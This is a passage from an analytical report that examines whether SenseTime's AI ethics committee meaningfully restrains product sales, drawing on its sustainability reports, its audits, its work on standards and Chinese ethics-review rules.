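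SenseTime's best reply is that it checks E3 products again after the sale and reserves the right to withdraw them. It may also have some leverage over customers because it sells software licences and cloud subscriptions. If it discovered an abuse, it could refuse to renew a licence or stop providing updates.

It is difficult to find out how police use a system, because it may run on a closed network and its operators may treat their watch lists as secret. The customers and users whom SenseTime consults would be the police, and a Uyghur whom the system tracked would probably never know which company made it. For the follow-up to work, SenseTime would need a contractual right to inspect search logs, and the police would have to honour it.

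### Refusing the state

Critics doubt that a Chinese company could act against its own government, even if an inspection found abuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a company committee's rules cannot override that duty.

This argument is strong for systems already in use, but weaker for new sales. A duty to assist an investigation does not oblige SenseTime to bid for every police contract. Its exit from its joint venture and its lack of Xinjiang sales in early 2021 also suggest that it had some freedom to stay out of a market. It could decline a tender on commercial grounds without accusing the police of wrongdoing.

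Even a quiet refusal could hurt SenseTime, however, because it depends on the state for investment as well as police contracts. State funds were among its shareholders before it went public, and most of the original cornerstone investors in its share sale were state-owned. The US sanctions were meant to punish SenseTime for helping the Chinese state, but they may have increased this dependence by driving away American money and technology, making it harder for the company to refuse the state's requests.

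The committee's publications give little indication of how it would handle such a conflict. Its September 2022 white paper, November 2022 report and December 2025 handbook mention neither Xinjiang nor the sanctions. The reasons may be legal or political, since a Chinese company would take a serious risk by discussing police abuses in Xinjiang. But the same pressure would presumably affect the committee's private decisions.

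SenseTime could answer part of the criticism without naming a customer or region. For example, it could disclose how many sales it has turned down because of the buyer's intended use, or publish a list of uses its contracts forbid. Its December 2021 statement, which cited its ethics council in response to the Treasury's accusations, did neither. The closest it has come is telling investors that it made no sales in Xinjiang for six months, and it defended its earlier sales there by citing Chinese law, not a decision by the committee.

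## What the published evidence shows

SenseTime and its critics disagree about whether the committee ever stops a product that the company wants to sell. The best evidence is in the sustainability reports that SenseTime publishes each year as a listed company. They are stronger evidence than a publicity handbook because the board is responsible for them. The directors declare in the 2025 report (*2025 年可持續發展報告*) that it contains no false records, misleading statements or material omissions.

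### Refusals

SenseTime's strongest evidence is that it had rejected 10% of product proposals by late 2021. If that figure is right, the review was more than a formality. But the figure is five years old and predates the risk grades and the company's move into generative AI. It also doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were later approved in a milder form.

The ethics chapters of SenseTime's reports for the last three years (*2023年可持續發展報告*, *Sustainability Report 2024* and the 2025 report) describe how a review works, but not how many reviews took place or how they ended.

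| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews completed | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Products in each risk grade | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Products changed, halted or withdrawn | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| Staff trained in AI ethics | No figure | No figure | No figure |
| AI ethics standards SenseTime had helped to write | 33 | 34 | More than 80 |

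In its 2025 report, SenseTime mentions separate ethics courses for research, product, sales and management staff, but not how many people took them. It does give figures for attendance at its information security courses (more than 2,100), the weight of its packaging (115.9 tonnes) and the number of events featuring its chess robots since 2022 (nearly 300).

The omission breaks no listing rule, because the Hong Kong exchange's reporting code asks companies for figures on packaging, product recalls and complaints, but not on ethics reviews. There is also a reasonable argument against publishing a refusal rate. A low rate might mean that reviewers are lax, or that product teams have learned not to propose anything objectionable. A company under pressure to show refusals might start counting trivial ones.

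That is a reason to explain the figures, though, rather than withhold them. Totals for each grade would identify no customer, and they would be informative because the grades are reviewed so differently. In 2025 SenseTime said that low-risk (E1) products mainly get a self-check, medium-risk products get a special assessment, and only high-risk products get a strict review throughout. If nine in ten products are E1, for example, the ethics reviewers look closely at very few products.

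SenseTime could also describe individual cases without naming anyone. It already has examples, because in 2025 it turned representative ethics cases from across its business into teaching material for staff. The case studies it publishes are different. Its 2023 report described a city platform in Yiwu, in eastern China, that can analyse 1,200 video streams with 42 algorithms. The algorithms detect smoke, overflowing bins, illegal street stalls and traffic offences, and count crowds. Users include the fire brigade and the transport bureau. An ethics committee should have had something to say about this type of product, but SenseTime does not give the platform's risk grade or any condition that reviewers attached to it.

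Two other figures are only weak evidence in the company's favor: no product recalls for health or safety reasons from 2023 to 2025, and no customer complaints in 2025. The recall figure covers only health and safety, so it might not include a product withdrawn on ethical grounds. The complaints figure probably relies on a very narrow definition of a complaint, since one of SenseTime's AI assistants alone has served more than three million users. This matters for the ethics review because checks after a sale depend partly on hearing from users.

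### From 34 standards to more than 80

SenseTime publishes only one ethics figure every year, the number of AI ethics standards it has helped to write. It reported 33 for 2023 (13 international and 20 Chinese) and 34 for 2024 (13 international and 21 Chinese). For 2025 it reported more than 80, with no breakdown.

SenseTime does not explain the jump. An increase of more than 46 in one year, after an increase of one the year before, looks more like a change in what the company counts than a rise in its output. It may have done more work, since it holds posts in about ten standards bodies, some of them in new fields such as humanoid robots. But the standards it says it led in 2025 concern digital humans for customer service, the deployment of language models, computing services and coding models. If SenseTime now counts such work as "AI ethics-related", the total could easily double without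 any more work on ethics.

However, the 2025 report states that its statistical methods match the previous year's unless otherwise noted, and it notes no change for this figure. Either that general statement is wrong here, or SenseTime joined work on dozens of ethics standards in a year and named very few of them.

Even a reliable count of the standards SenseTime has helped write would be weak evidence about the committee. Helping to write a standard can mean leading the drafting or sending comments, and a company can do either without rejecting any products.

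### Checks by insiders and outsiders

SenseTime first audited its ethics work in 2023. Its audit department worked with ethics experts to check whether staff carried out the product review effectively and whether the rules suited their purpose. SenseTime reported that the process was running well and that the auditors had suggested improvements, but it did not say what the improvements were. An internal audit can find faults, particularly missing paperwork and skipped steps, but its weakness is that the auditors and the reviewers work for the same management.

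The 2024 audit could have provided much better evidence. It covered the governance system, the online review platform, the review standards and, most importantly, review projects. An outsider who read the project files would know whether the reviewers had ever refused anything of value, but SenseTime does not name the auditor or publish any findings. It says "we have systematically reviewed" the ethics work "based on an audit project by an external third-party", which could mean that the outsider did the whole audit or that SenseTime did its own review starting from the outsider's work. The company promised to improve its process in light of the results, but the 2025 report does not mention a further ethics audit or say what changed after this one.

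In 2025 SenseTime took part in a pilot run by the science ministry and the State Administration for Market Regulation to certify the management systems of ethics committees. The report for that year does not include the result. A certificate would be worth having because SenseTime does not control the scheme. But such certification usually tests whether an organisation has suitable procedures and follows them, so a committee with excellent records could pass even if critics would find its decisions indefensible.

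Outsiders have tested some of SenseTime's other work more openly. In 2023 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, gave SenseTime's SenseAvatar platform, which generates digital humans, an "L3 Excellent" grade for how it manages generated content. The company also holds several certificates for information security and the handling of personal data, including ISO 27001 and ISO 27701. These checks show that SenseTime has a system for keeping data safe, but they don't address whether it should have supplied the camera that collected the data.

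SenseTime's sustainability reports have had less scrutiny than its accounts. The 2025 report contains no statement from an outside auditor, and its index to the GRI standards, a widely used reporting framework, omits the entry on external assurance. At least one figure has changed without explanation. SenseTime said in its 2023 report that no corruption case against the company or its staff had been brought and concluded that year, but its 2025 report lists one corruption lawsuit for 2023. The two reports may define a case differently. The discrepancy is small, but it shows why readers would want someone outside the company to check a refusal rate if SenseTime ever published one.

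Firms that rate companies on environmental and social matters, and scholars who compare ethics policies, can evaluate the committee only in part because they generally work from what a company discloses. SenseTime should do well in any comparison of policies, since it has a chair, a charter, risk grades and a staged review, but no one can score its decisions from its disclosures.

### Honours and the UN listing

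SenseTime's 2024 report lists two dozen honours, mostly from Chinese business media and industry groups. They recognise the company as an employer, an innovator or a donor, and none of the titles refers to product review. One of them, an award for inclusive impact from the UN's AI for Good summit, went to a single SenseTime project.

The award closest to the committee's work came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA), an industry body whose working group on the ethics of science and technology named SenseTime an outstanding member for 2024. SenseTime had joined the group in 2023, and a member of SenseTime's ethics committee became one of the group's deputy heads. The award is therefore praise from colleagues for participation, though it may well be deserved, since active members do much of the work in such groups.

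The same caution applies to a certificate that the rector of the United Nations University gave the committee's chair. It recognised SenseTime's contribution to research on AI governance, and SenseTime had supported the university's report on how different countries' ethics rules, regulations and standards can work together.

According to SenseTime, the UN selected the company's Code of Ethics for AI Sustainable Development as one of the "key publication references" in a resource guide on AI strategies published in June 2021, and no other AI company in Asia achieved this. This is SenseTime's most prominent honour, and the company has included it in its corporate history in every sustainability report from 2023 to 2025.

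The UN resource guide points readers to useful documents, so the inclusion of SenseTime's code suggests that the compilers thought it worth reading. That is to SenseTime's credit, as few Chinese companies had published anything comparable at the time. Inclusion does not mean that the UN inspected the company or endorsed its conduct. The guide also predates SenseTime's risk grades, so it cannot be evidence that the present review works.

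### Writing the rules

SenseTime helps shape many of the rules that apply to it. It became leader of the national working group on face-recognition standards in 2019 and still listed itself as leader in its report for 2025. It also sits on the national subcommittee for biometrics. In 2023 it was deputy leader of a national working group on trustworthy AI, and the chair of SenseTime's ethics committee now helps lead the national working group on AI governance.

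Companies commonly write technical standards. They know the technology, and rules that officials drafted without them would probably be unworkable. SenseTime also writes standards with others. More than 30 companies, universities and other organisations worked on the national standard for customer-service digital humans that it led in 2025.

Standards often settle questions that look technical but are partly ethical. A standard for face recognition might require a system to log every search or merely recommend it, and might set a maximum error rate for the whole population or for each ethnic group separately. Companies that sell these systems have an interest in the cheaper option, while the people filmed have an interest in the stricter one and are much less likely to have an engineer at standards meetings.

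This also affects how much weight to give SenseTime's claims of compliance, because the national standards it says a product meets may be ones it helped to draft. The certification pilot raises the same problem. SenseTime was a candidate in it and also an adviser, since it describes its role as contributing replicable experience to a national framework for certifying AI ethics.

In 2025, SenseTime made a cooperation agreement with Indonesia and gave expert comments on drafts of the country's national AI strategy and ethics guidelines. A government with few specialists of its own may welcome the help, but it should also bear in mind that SenseTime sells AI systems.

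Voluntary commitments could offset some of this by giving outsiders a promise to hold the company to. AIIA issued safety commitments for AI companies in December 2024. SenseTime does not mention them in the ethics chapter of its 2024 report or in its 2025 report, although it records joining a different initiative, on human-centred AI, as one of the first 25 members in November 2024. The omission does not show whether SenseTime signed the AIIA commitments. If it did, it has not explained how it is keeping them in its main yearly account of its ethics work.

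### What the law now requires

Chinese law now requires many AI companies to have an ethics committee, so the fact that SenseTime has one is weaker evidence of unusual commitment than it was in 2020, and how the committee works matters more. The general measures on ethics review took effect in December 2023, and the AI measures of April 2026 added to them.

| Subject | Chinese rules | SenseTime's committee |
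|---|---|---|
| Size | At least seven members | Six in 2021 and 2022; no later figure |
| Outsiders | Some members from outside the organisation | At least a third |
| Attendance | At least five members for a full review | No published rule |
| Approval | Two-thirds of the members present | No published rule |
| Follow-up | Normally at least once a year | After sale for high-risk and some medium-risk products; no published interval |
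| Reporting | Registration and a yearly report to the government | No figures on reviews in the sustainability reports for 2023 to 2025 |

SenseTime's rule on outside members is stricter than the law, which sets no minimum share. The committee SenseTime described in 2022 had one member fewer than the measures require, but they were not yet in force. SenseTime revised the committee's charter in 2024, the first full year under the measures, and may have added a member then.

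If the committee had seven members instead of six, its outsiders would have a joint veto, which is more power than SenseTime has ever said they have. In a committee of six, the four executives hold exactly the two-thirds of votes needed to approve a product, so they could do so even if both outsiders objected. In a committee of seven, SenseTime's rule would require at least three outsiders. Approval would then take five votes, so the four insiders would need the support of at least one outsider.

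The veto would depend on attendance, however. If only five members came to a meeting and four of them were executives, the executives could win the vote by themselves. The veto would also apply only to cases that the ethics reviewers refer to the full committee.

The rules do little about the critics' main concern. They are aimed at research and development, so they do not require a check on each customer who buys a system. SenseTime's own review does not include such a check either.

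They may matter more for SenseTime's newer businesses. SenseTime's car division has a product that watches the driver and, if it detects something abnormal, stops the car and calls for help. The AI measures require outside experts to re-examine some projects, and an autonomous system like this is a likely candidate. SenseTime does not say in its 2025 report whether any of its products has been re-examined in this way.

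SenseTime is reorganising its car, medical, home robot and retail businesses into companies with their own chief executives and fundraising. The medical company attracted outside investors twice in 2025. SenseTime has not said whether its ethics committee will keep the power to stop these companies' products as they become more independent of the group.

The reporting duty could help outsiders most, at least indirectly. An organisation with a registered committee must report to the government on the committee's work by the end of March each year. If SenseTime does this, it already compiles much of the information missing from its sustainability reports and could publish the totals with very little extra work.
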